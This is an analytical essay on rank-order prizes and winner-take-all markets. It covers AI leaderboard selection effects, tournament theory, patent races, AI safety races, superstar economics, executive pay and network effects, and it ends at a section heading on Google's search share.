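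Some errors do not shrink with more votes. Arena turns some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in the resulting votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation in May 2026.

A more serious criticism is that some developers can choose which scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million votes and found that a few companies had tested many private versions of a model and were free to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all the versions were equally good, the highest score among them would be partly luck. In their simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the score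 by about 100 points.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to fade as new users vote on the released model. The disagreement is mostly about the spread. The best of ten random draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points needs a standard deviation of about 65. Voting error is much smaller. A 10-point margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 5, so the best of 50 draws would gain about 11 points, which matches LMArena's figure. Scores could vary as much as the 100-point gain requires only if some versions were really better than others, and then the developer who picks the best one has a better model.

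LMArena's figure is therefore more plausible as an estimate of pure luck, but it does not address the complaint about incentives. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that LMArena's first reply skipped the most interesting point, that companies could submit dozens of versions and quietly withdraw all but the winner. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes are in.

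Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. In their experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Against a fixed opponent, that increase would equal about 200 Elo points. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human voters. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the critics work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. But even the 11 points that LMArena concedes are more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

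## Prizes that depend on rank

The top model on Arena leads the second by only a few rating points, but a customer who wants only the top model pays nothing for the second. Employers, sports and patent offices often reward people by rank rather than by margin. Such prizes also affect how hard competitors try.

### The Lazear–Rosen model

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, gave the standard account. Two workers each produce an output equal to their effort plus luck. The one with the higher output receives a prize W₁ and the other a smaller prize W₂, whatever the margin. An extra unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning by g, the probability density of the difference in luck at the point where the two outputs tie. Each worker therefore adds effort until

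(W₁ − W₂) × g = marginal cost of effort

Equally able workers choose the same effort, so luck alone decides who wins. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g = 1/(2σ√π).

Suppose two salespeople each sign about 100 contracts a year without special effort, each contract is worth $100 to the firm, and whoever signs more wins the larger of two prizes. Signing x more contracts takes effort worth $5x², so the effort for one more is worth about $10x. Ideally each would sign ten more, because beyond that the effort for another contract is worth more than $100. If luck has a standard deviation of 20 contracts, an extra contract raises the chance of winning by 1.41 percentage points. For that increase to be worth $100 to a salesperson, the prizes must differ by $7,090. Competition for staff forces the firm to pay out what the two produce, an average of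 $11,000 each, so the winner gets $14,545 and the loser $7,455.

The winner earns 95 per cent more than a colleague who is just as good. If luck had twice the standard deviation, g would halve and the difference in prizes would have to double. A wide pay gap is therefore no evidence of a wide gap in ability, and the pay gap may be widest where ability matters least. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although the person's skills do not. In their account, the president's salary serves to motivate the vice-presidents.

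If one salesperson really is 5 per cent better, and so averages 5.5 more contracts, that person wins 58 per cent of the time and can expect about 10 per cent more pay. The expected pay gap is therefore about twice the performance gap, although the pay gap in any single year is 95 per cent in one direction or the other.

When luck has too little effect on results, the scheme fails because neither salesperson has a reason to keep up the effort that the formula prescribes. At a standard deviation of two contracts, the formula gives a difference in prizes of only $709. A salesperson who works for the prize expects $11,000 and puts in $500 worth of effort, which leaves $10,500. One who makes no special effort almost certainly loses but still collects $10,646.

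### Why pay by rank?

A commission of $100 per contract would produce the same effort, and Lazear and Rosen prove that workers who don't mind risk do equally well under both schemes. One reason to pay by rank is that it can be easier to observe than output. Firms can count a salesperson's contracts, so they usually pay commission, but they can hardly measure what each candidate for company president would add to profits.

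Another reason to pay by rank is that it protects workers from shared luck. In a recession everyone's sales fall, which lowers their commissions but leaves their ranking the same. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, showed that when workers dislike risk, the best tournament is worse than the best individual contracts if there is no shared luck, but better if shared luck varies enough.

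Rank prizes also reward sabotage. In the example, making a colleague lose one contract improves a salesperson's chance of winning exactly as much as signing one does, so it is worth $100 to the saboteur and costs the firm $100. A salesperson on commission would gain nothing from it. Tournament pay is therefore a poor fit for firms whose executives can damage each other's work.

The other side effect is excessive risk. Suppose a salesperson is 20 contracts behind on average and has a 24 per cent chance of winning. A gamble that triples the standard deviation of the salesperson's own luck raises that chance to 38 per cent. Even if the gamble also lowers the salesperson's average by ten contracts, the chance is still 32 per cent, so the salesperson gains from a strategy that loses the firm money. The leader has the opposite incentive, to avoid risk.

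### Do people respond as the model predicts?

Professional golf is a convenient test because its prizes and scores are public. Ehrenberg and Bognanno (1990), in *Do Tournaments Have Incentive Effects?*, studied 39 tournaments on the American men's tour of 1984. Nearly all of them gave 18 per cent of the prize money to the winner, 10.8 per cent to second place and 6.8 per cent to third. If the winner takes 279 strokes and the runner-up 280, the winner takes 0.36 per cent fewer strokes and earns 67 per cent more money. The percentage gap in money is nearly 190 times the percentage gap in strokes.

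Ehrenberg and Bognanno found that, after allowing for the course, the weather and the players' ability, an extra $100,000 in total prize money was associated with scores 1.1 strokes lower over the four rounds. The most common total was $400,000. Prize money made almost no difference in the first two rounds, which suggests that it helped tired players keep concentrating in the later ones. In the final round, players with more to gain from moving up also scored better. On most measures, a potential gain one standard deviation above average was associated with a score 1.0 to 1.7 strokes lower.

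The final-round effect appeared only among players already guaranteed a place on the next year's tour. The others had to worry about their earnings for the whole year, so they stood to gain more from a single event than its prize. A weakness of the study is that it covers many golfers but only 39 tournaments. When Ehrenberg and Bognanno used one average per tournament, the effect of prize money was the same size but only borderline statistically significant.

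Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) tested the model in the laboratory with 225 students at New York University. Each student chose an effort level from 0 to 100, with higher levels costing more, and the experimenters added a random number from a range 80 wide. The higher total won the larger prize. According to Preuß, Schweda and Worch, in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*, average effort approached the level the model predicted over 12 rounds. But individual choices varied widely, with more than three times the variance found under piece rates.

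*Testing the Theory of Tournaments* (Knoeber and Thurman, 1994) uses data on American farmers who raise chickens under contract and whose pay depends on how they compare with other growers. Raising all the prizes by the same amount did not change performance, which fits the theory that only the difference between prizes matters. More able growers took fewer risks, as the theory predicts for leaders. The companies that ran the contests tried to handicap the better growers or to avoid mixing growers of different ability.

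### Unequal rivals

Handicaps make sense because a large lead discourages both sides. If one of the two salespeople starts 40 contracts ahead, luck is less likely to bring them level, and g falls to 37 per cent of its value when they start level. An extra contract is worth only $37 to either of them, and both cut their extra effort from ten contracts to fewer than four. A head start of 5.5 contracts reduces extra effort only to 9.8 contracts.

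A handicap equal to the whole head start would restore full effort, but the better workers would then prefer to compete among themselves. Lazear and Rosen calculate that when the ability gap is small, a handicap of half that gap makes both types of worker equally willing to take part.

In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the economist Jennifer Brown tested whether a superstar discourages rivals by comparing golf tournaments with and without Tiger Woods during the years when he dominated the sport. An earlier version, quoted in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, found that the better players took 0.8 more strokes per tournament when Woods took part. Weaker players, who had little chance of first place anyway, scored about the same. Brown estimated that without this effect Woods would have won $48.4 million in prize money from 1999 to 2006, about a ninth less than the $54.5 million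 he did win, according to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011).

Harder courses probably don't explain the scores, although Woods chose which tournaments to enter and may have favored them. A hard course should hurt weaker players too, and Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* reports that the effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump. Brown also found no sign that rivals played more riskily or felt intimidated, and concluded that they did not try as hard.

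Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) used the tour's nearly random pairings and found that golfers paired with Woods did no worse. This is evidence against intimidation, but not against Brown's explanation, because Woods reduces everyone's chance of first place, including that of golfers in other pairs. Other results are harder to reconcile with Brown's explanation. Theory predicted that students whose effort cost twice as much as their rivals' would make half as much effort, but in the laboratory they made more than that. Gürtler and Gürtler (2015) also showed that unequal ability can sometimes raise effort. It is therefore still unclear how large a lead has to be before rivals give up.

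### Patent races

A one-day lead can decide a patent race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, consider a patent that would repay one firm's research but not two firms'. The more experience a firm has, the more likely it is to make the discovery in any given month. Firm A starts a day before firm B, and both work at the same pace, so A always has one more day of experience.

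If both carried on, A would eventually have enough experience to expect a profit from then on, even with B still in the race. B would not quite have reached that point and would have to leave, because continuing would lose money. B can foresee this from the start. Because research also loses money in the early months, when a discovery is unlikely, B does best never to begin, although its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as A's.

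The previous section's research contest, in which a 5 per cent lead gave a 51 per cent chance of winning, assumed that the firm behind keeps competing. Here the small lead wins the whole prize because the rival, B, decides not to compete. This happens only if B can never get ahead in experience and both firms know it.

If B has a chance to leapfrog A, it may stay in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues divide the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. B may get lucky and finish the first stage before A. B is then the favourite, and A may have to quit.

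A firm can also leapfrog if its rival sees its progress only after a delay. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, and in each period a firm can advance one step for $4 million or two steps for $20 million. Neither sees the other's choice until the period ends. If both pass the finishing line in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. When the leader needs one more step, expected profits are:

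| Position of the follower | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Level | $30m | $30m |
| One step behind | $80m | nothing |
| Two steps behind | $96m | nothing |

If the firms are level, both sprint, and each pays $20 million for an even chance of $100 million. If one is a step behind, it can still tie by sprinting while the leader takes a single step. If the leader always took the cheaper single step, the follower would sprint. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit and the sprint would be wasted. Both therefore choose at random. The leader sprints 60 per cent of the time, and the follower sprints 32 per cent of the time and otherwise quits. A follower two steps behind cannot catch up even by sprinting, so it quits, and the leader finishes slowly and cheaply.

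Shorter delays reduce the lead needed to drive the follower out, until almost any lead is enough. Fudenberg and colleagues find that both firms can expect a profit with enough uncertainty about the discovery and a long enough delay, so a small disadvantage does not always make the race worthless. AI developers also see little of each other's unreleased work, such as the model OpenAI used to match Fable 5.2 after eight days.

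### Racing to the Precipice

A follower in a patent race can respond to a lead by quitting, but an AI developer might cut safety instead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability of avoiding disaster.

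If there is no disaster, the winner's payoff is 1 and every other team's is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster gives every team zero, so the model assumes that it hurts them all equally.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ, which is also the most it could then expect to gain. By accepting defeat, it expects (1 − e)s. It will accept defeat as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of at most Δ/e. For a lead of 0.05, or a twentieth of the advantage a team would gain by dropping all precautions, this gives:

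| Loser's payoff if there is no disaster | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 1 | none |

In this model a small lead is dangerous because the leader can take few precautions without falling behind. Extra teams increase the danger by narrowing the gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and losers get nothing, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

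*Racing to the precipice* also reports, as a surprising result, that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other. If two such teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 per cent. The unknown capabilities act like luck in the Lazear–Rosen model. They make cutting corners less certain to bring victory, and so less tempting.

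### Is the prize really all or nothing?

In the table, the room for safety depends heavily on the loser's payoff. If losing a safe race is worth 95 per cent as much as winning, even a 0.05 lead leaves room for full safety. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives reasons why the winner might not take everything. Several developers might reach advanced AI within a short time of one another, and espionage or independent discovery might make a monopoly impossible. These reasons are less reassuring if the first developer could use even a short lead to stop the others.

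*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds luck and the option of a moratorium. The front-runner's chance of winning is a smooth function of its lead, in the difference form described in the previous section. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser 1 − W, and the paper sets safety at 0.85 for a country that races. Suppose this means a 15 per cent chance of disaster if that country wins, and that two equal countries could each be sure of victory by racing while the other pauses. If both pause, each expects 1 − W/2, while one that races alone expects 0.85. Racing alone is therefore better only if W is above 0.3. Below that level, self-interest is enough to sustain a pause if each country expects the other to pause. But a country that expects the other to race does better to race too, since the risk of disaster is then 15 per cent either way.

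In other models, safety depends on time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the chance of a safe outcome rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. It also describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which a developer that trusts its own precautions more than its rivals' has an extra reason to finish first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that repeatedly choose their speed and share a risk of disaster. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises their results, the firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* not knowing capabilities made the teams safer. The results probably differ because the earlier model has a single round, in which knowing a rival's strength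 only shows a team how much safety it must give up to win. In a repeated race, each firm holds back only while it can see the other doing so.

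## Markets that the best seller can serve alone

Markets can produce rewards as lopsided as a tournament's without an organiser to set them, because customers who can all buy from the best seller have little reason to buy from the second best. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained this in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981).

### Rosen's two conditions

Rosen's first condition is that several worse performances do not replace a better one. Entertainment meets this condition. The economist Felix Koenig says in the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023) that listening to two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than listening to one good show. Bricklaying doesn't meet it, because someone who can't get a fast bricklayer can hire two slow ones, so bricklayers' pay stays in proportion to their speed.

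The second condition is that one seller can serve a large market at little extra cost. Suppose people pay 5 per cent more to hear a comedian who is 5 per cent better, and the cost of reaching m listeners rises with m^k. Each comedian adds listeners until the next one costs as much to reach as a ticket brings in. Income after costs is then proportional to

p^(k/(k − 1))

where p is the ticket price. If k = 2, doubling the audience quadruples the cost, and the better comedian earns 10 per cent more. If k = 1.1, doubling the audience multiplies the cost by 2.14, and the better comedian earns 71 per cent more. At k = 1.02 the better comedian earns twelve times as much. In a hall with a fixed number of seats, which nobody can enlarge at any price, the difference is back to 5 per cent.

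This calculation leaves out price competition, which limits what the winner can charge. Suppose every listener values one comedian's show at $21 and another's at $20, and that performing costs nothing.

| Listeners in the market | Each comedian can reach | The best earns | The second-best earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | $4,200 | $4,000 |
| 400 | everyone | $400 | nothing |
| 10,000 | everyone | $10,000 | nothing |
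| 1 million | everyone | $1 million | nothing |
| 1 million | 500,000 | $10.5 million | $10 million |

When two performers can each reach only half the market, both sell out at the full value of their shows. If both can reach everyone, they undercut each other until the second-best charges almost nothing and the better performer can charge only $1, the difference in value between their shows. The better performer's income is therefore the quality gap multiplied by the number of listeners, so it grows in proportion to the market. In a small market, the better performer earns less than before, and needs 4,200 listeners to match the income from the old hall.

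Even a modest limit on the best seller's capacity leaves customers for the second-best. If the best comedian could reach only 900,000 of the million listeners, the second could charge the other 100,000 the full $20 and earn $2 million. A shortage of chips can limit an AI developer in the same way.

*Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) points out that many conditions must hold for a star to be both very popular and very rich. If several performers are equally good, one may serve the whole market, but competition keeps that performer's income down to what the others could earn in an ordinary job. A performer who is far better than the rest may prefer to charge a high price and serve a smaller audience. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri, 2012) shows that markets in which a few sellers earn most of the money can arise without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality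 may not bring large differences in earnings in those markets.

### Chief executives

A chief executive can run only one large company at a time, so the best one cannot serve the whole market. Small differences in talent can still bring large differences in pay, because companies differ so much in size. A company also cannot combine several ordinary executives into one "super-worker" (Autor 2026, *Superstars & Mediocrities*), so pay need not be proportional to skill.

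Suppose any company would be worth 0.01 per cent more under executive A than under executive B. That difference is $10 million for a company valued at $100 billion and $2.5 million for one valued at $25 billion. The larger company outbids the smaller one for A, who earns at least $2.5 million more than B.

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, extend this bidding to the 500 largest American companies. In their model the best executive runs the largest company, the second-best runs the next largest, and so on. At each step up, pay rises by the company's value multiplied by the extra percentage that a slightly better executive would add. In practice pay rises roughly with the cube root of company size. From this relationship and figures for 2004, they infer how much executives differ in talent. If company number 250, worth $25 billion, hired the best executive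 for a year at no extra salary, its value would rise by 0.016 per cent, or about $4 million. Yet the best executive would earn more than six times as much as number 250 (250^(1/3) ≈ 6.3).

The sixfold figure assumes that the largest company is 250 times the size of the 250th largest, which would make it worth about $6 trillion, far more than any company in 2004. A company 60 times the size of the 250th largest would pay 3.9 times as much as that company does. The pay gap also looks less strange in dollars, since 0.016 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion is $160 million.

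The model fits some periods well. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American companies rose about sixfold, and so did their chief executives' pay. In any one year, a company six times larger than another pays only about 1.8 times as much, but when every company grows sixfold, all the bidders can offer six times more. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that the two still moved together during the financial crisis. From 2007 to 2009, company values fell by 17 per cent and pay by 28 per cent. By 2011, values had risen 19 per cent and pay 22 per cent from their 2009 levels. The model does not fit the period from 1936 to 1970, when executives' pay hardly changed although companies grew.

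Critics think executives are paid so much because they have power over the boards that set their salaries. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a dollar of profit from luck raises pay about as much as any other dollar of profit, and that better-governed companies reward luck less. Gabaix and Landier reply that if such power explained the whole rise in pay since 1980, the average chief executive would be "stealing" about 80 per cent of his pay. They also find that companies whose governance is two standard deviations worse on a standard index pay only 11 per cent more.

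Their own model weakens that second reply. They calculate that if a tenth of companies wanted to pay their executives twice as much as similar companies do, pay would double everywhere, because the others would have to keep up. Badly governed companies could therefore push up pay at well-governed ones, and comparing the two groups would miss most of the effect.

Companies also bid for chief executives less than the model assumes. *The Market for CEOs* (Cziraki and Jenter, 2022) found that more than 80 per cent of new chief executives are current or former employees or board members of the company that appoints them, and that companies hire away another company's chief executive in only 3 per cent of cases. A separate study of private-equity buyouts, also called *The Market for CEOs*, found that over 75 per cent of new chief executives came from outside. So an outside market exists, but large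 public companies seldom use it. Tiny differences in talent could support the pay gaps we see if companies bid freely for executives, which is doubtful.

### The arrival of television

Gabaix and Landier have to infer talent from pay, so their figures can't independently show that a larger market widens the gap. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) tested this using the spread of television in the United States.

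Early television stations mostly had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience. Koenig estimates that a station's launch nearly tripled the audiences of top entertainers. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, programmes could be filmed in one place and shown everywhere, and local filming declined. The government had used fixed characteristics such as population to decide which places would get stations first. In 1948 it discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years, which left some places waiting just as their turn came.

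Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 to compare how the incomes of actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers changed across 722 local labour markets, with and without television stations. In places with filming, each station raised the share of entertainers who were among the top 1 per cent of American earners by 4 percentage points, from a base of 4 per cent. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Middle-income jobs became rarer and badly paid ones more common. Wherever a television signal reached, employment of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent, though the fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent.

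Several checks support television as the cause. No such change occurred in places where the government had blocked licences, or among doctors, engineers and managers in the places that did get stations. Entertainers moving between cities could explain at most a quarter of the effect. The effect on top incomes had also disappeared by 1970, after filming moved elsewhere. The organist Korla Pandit, a local star with his own show in Los Angeles, did not become famous nationally and was reportedly teaching piano again by the 1960s.

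This is strong evidence that a larger reachable market widens the gap between the top and everyone else, but it does not show whether the people at the top were better. About 60 per cent of later television stars were already in the top tenth of earners in 1940, so stations mostly hired people who had succeeded before. That earlier success may have come from talent or from already being well known.

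### Stars without superior talent

Adler argued in 1985 that stars are often no more talented than many far less successful performers. People enjoy an artist more as they learn more about the work, and they learn partly by talking to friends and reading the news. Both are easier when the artist is popular, so listeners prefer artists whom other listeners already know. If several artists are equally good, one may get slightly more listeners by chance or through publicity, and that small lead can grow as it attracts more listeners.

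When listeners copy each other, the gap between singers becomes larger and the winner harder to predict, as a simple model shows. Two equally good singers start with one fan each, and every new listener copies a fan chosen at random. In the long run every division of the audience is equally likely, so luck alone gives an even chance that one singer will end up with more than three-quarters of it. If one singer is better, and listeners are 5 per cent more likely to copy any given fan of hers, she is ahead only about two-thirds of the time after a million listeners. If listeners had ignored each other and favoured her by the same 5 per cent, she would almost certainly be ahead, but with only 51 per cent of the audience.

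Salganik, Dodds and Watts found both effects in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006). On the experiment's website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an independent group, who saw no information about other people's choices, or to a group who could see how often others had downloaded each song. They split the second group into eight "worlds", which all had the same songs and started with no downloads. People in each world saw only the download counts from that world.

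The same songs did not win in every world. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th out of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. Decision Science News, in *What determines the music we like?*, quotes the paper on the view that small differences in quality produce larger differences in success, but that alone would have made the same songs win everywhere. Downloads were also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. When a second version of the experiment listed the songs in order of popularity, both inequality and unpredictability increased.

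Quality still mattered. The songs that the independent group rated best rarely did badly and those it rated worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A song among the five best had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five. The songs were free and nobody advertised them, so we can't use the experiment to judge how luck compares with price or marketing in the real music business.

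### Telling quality from luck

Adler and Rosen disagree about what happens when an equally good newcomer offers a lower price. In Rosen's theory, the newcomer can take the whole market, so a star who stops being better will not last. In Adler's, customers stay with the star because everyone else does. To tell which theory fits a market, an assessor can check whether customers switched after past price cuts or after rivals caught up in quality.

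Separate markets also help to distinguish quality from luck, because they work like the Music Lab's worlds. If the same product wins in countries whose customers pay little attention to each other, quality is the more likely explanation. If the countries have similar tastes but different favourites, the differences are probably due to luck.

A blind comparison, in which people judge products without knowing which is which, is more direct but easy to misread. A small lead for the dominant product fits either theory, because Rosen argues that a small lead can win the whole market. If the dominant product tied or lost, that would be evidence for luck. Adler adds that a fair comparison requires people to know both products equally well, because familiarity with the star makes a less popular rival seem worse than it is.

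Dominance that comes from luck can also fade. In another music experiment, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed participants a false ranking that presented the least popular songs as the most popular. Most songs then became more or less popular in line with the false ranking, but the very best eventually recovered. An assessor should therefore give more weight to dominance that has survived several changes of product or fashion. Luck and quality are partly inseparable for products that improve with their number of users, because popularity then raises quality.

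### Superstar firms

Companies can become superstars too. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that globalisation and new technology have made customers more responsive to price and quality, which has shifted sales to the most productive companies in each industry. These companies spend a smaller share of their income on wages, so as they grow, workers' share of the industry's income falls.

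American census data from 1982 to 2012 fit this account. In the average retail industry, the four largest companies' share of sales rose from about 15 per cent to about 30. Workers' share of income fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated. It fell mainly because companies with low wage shares grew, while the typical company's wage share changed little. Concentration also rose most where technology was advancing fastest, which suggests that the leading companies grew because they were better.

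High profits could equally come from weak competition. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that average prices at listed American companies rose from 21 per cent above the cost of producing one more unit in 1980 to 61 per cent above it in 2016. The increase came mostly from the companies with the highest markups, and from their growing share of sales. Both explanations can be right, since a company may win customers by being better and then use its position to charge more.

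Concentration is also much older than the internet. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) found that the largest 1 per cent of American corporations held about 70 per cent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by the late 2010s. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and output also grew faster there. Weak competition alone can't easily explain this, because companies that hold back supply to raise prices should slow their industry's growth.

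Trends in concentration can also depend on the size of the market. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021) found that in many American industries sales had become more concentrated nationally but less concentrated locally. When a national chain opens a shop in a new town, its share of the national market grows, but the town's customers usually have one more shop to choose from.

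## Network effects and the case of web search

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless until somebody else has one. A small lead in users can then grow by itself, because additional users improve the product as well as making it better known. Web search is a good place to test how strong this effect is, because a lawsuit has made Google's internal figures public and economists have run experiments with two of its rivals.

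### Direct, indirect and data-based effects

Messaging apps have a direct network effect, because each new user is one more person the others can reach. If every user gains equally from every other, the total value of the network grows with the square of its size, so 5 per cent more users make it about 10 per cent more valuable. Most people want to reach only a few dozen others, so the increase in value is usually smaller.

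The network effect is indirect for games consoles. Studios write games for the consoles with the most owners, and buyers want those games, though they don't care how many strangers own the same console.

Search engines have a data-based network effect. They record which results people click and use those clicks to rank results for the next person who types the same words. A court can order a company to share this data with a rival because data can be copied, unlike a user's circle of friends on a social network. Additional data may also become less valuable as it accumulates, because the thousandth click on a result improves a search engine's rankings less than the tenth.

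### How expectations pick a winner

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro gave the standard account in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). In their model, customers guess how many people will use each product, firms decide how much to sell, and the market is in equilibrium when the guesses turn out right. More than one set of guesses can turn out right.

Suppose two messaging apps are each worth $10 a year to a customer, plus $1 for every hundred other users, and there are 1,000 customers. If everyone expects the others to choose app A, then A is worth about $20 and B only $10. They all choose A, even if it costs several dollars more or B is $5 better in itself, and the expectation comes true. The same reasoning works for B, so one of two identical apps can end up with all the customers and the other with none.

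If users of A and B could message each other, both apps would be worth about $20 and A would lose its advantage. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small networks tend to want it.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur asked how a market arrives at one of these outcomes when customers come one at a time and look only at what earlier customers chose. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), half the customers prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose a customer's favourite is worth $100 and the other technology $75, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds $10 to its value. One possible sequence is:

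| Adopter | Prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | Users of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $100 | $75 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 | B | $85 | $100 | B | 1–1 |
| 3 | A | $110 | $85 | A | 2–1 |
| 4 | A | $120 | $85 | A | 3–1 |
| 5 | B | $105 | $110 | B | 3–2 |
| 6 | A | $130 | $95 | A | 4–2 |
| 7 | A | $140 | $95 | A | 5–2 |
| 8 | B | $125 | $120 | A | 6–2 |

The eighth adopter prefers B by $25 but chooses A, because A's lead of three users is worth $30. Everyone after that also chooses A, so the market has locked in. The same eight people could have locked the market into B if they had arrived in a different order. If the three who prefer B had come first, the next person would have found B worth $105 and A worth $100.

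With these numbers, a technology wins as soon as it is three users ahead, which takes nine adopters on average. If 5 per cent more people prefer A than prefer B, A's chance of winning is 1.05³/(1.05³ + 1), or 54 per cent. This is Tullock's contest formula with a decisiveness of 3. If each earlier adopter added only $1, a technology would need to be 26 users ahead, and A's chance would rise to 78 per cent. Stronger network effects therefore make the outcome depend more on luck, because the market locks in before the technology that more people prefer has had time to pull ahead.

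The market can also lock in to the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same tastes. Technology A starts at a value of 10 and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone else. Beyond 30 adopters, B would have been better, but nobody gains by being the first to choose it.

The adopters in Arthur's model don't look ahead, and in this version nobody owns the technologies. If someone owned B and expected it to become better, they could give it away to the first few dozen users and recover the cost later.

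### When a market tips

Economists say that a market tips when it moves to one product after that product's share passes some level. Tipping requires network effects that are strong compared with differences in taste. If the value added by extra users in Arthur's market stopped growing at $20, it could never outweigh a $25 preference, and both technologies would keep their supporters. A network effect that levels off early may therefore produce a large firm but not a monopoly.

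Tipping also requires that people find it difficult or expensive to multihome, the economists' term for using several competing products at once. Someone with two messaging apps on the same phone can reach the users of both, so neither app gains much from being larger. Multihoming is harder with keyboard layouts because few people want to learn two.

Finally, the leading product must be able to serve everyone. If it slows down or gets crowded as users join, some people will prefer the smaller rival.

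### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of lock-in. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, and employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. The layout dates from the 1870s and was designed partly to stop the typebars from jamming, a problem that later machines didn't have. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. According to US Navy experiments from the 1940s that David cited, faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

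Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. The Navy study had treated its two groups of typists differently, and Dvorak himself had probably run it. In a government test in 1956, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. They then improved more slowly than typists who had received extra training on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that an employer with a large typing pool would have kept the whole gain from retraining, so if retraining paid for itself in ten days, somebody would have done it.

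The reply is convincing about Dvorak's keyboard, and it removes the best-known evidence that markets lock in to much worse products. It does not refute Arthur's mechanism, because QWERTY may still have won by chance over layouts that were about as good, and a keyboard that is a few per cent faster isn't worth relearning to type for. Lock-in protects a leader more reliably from a slightly better rival than from a much better one.

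### Four explanations of Google's share

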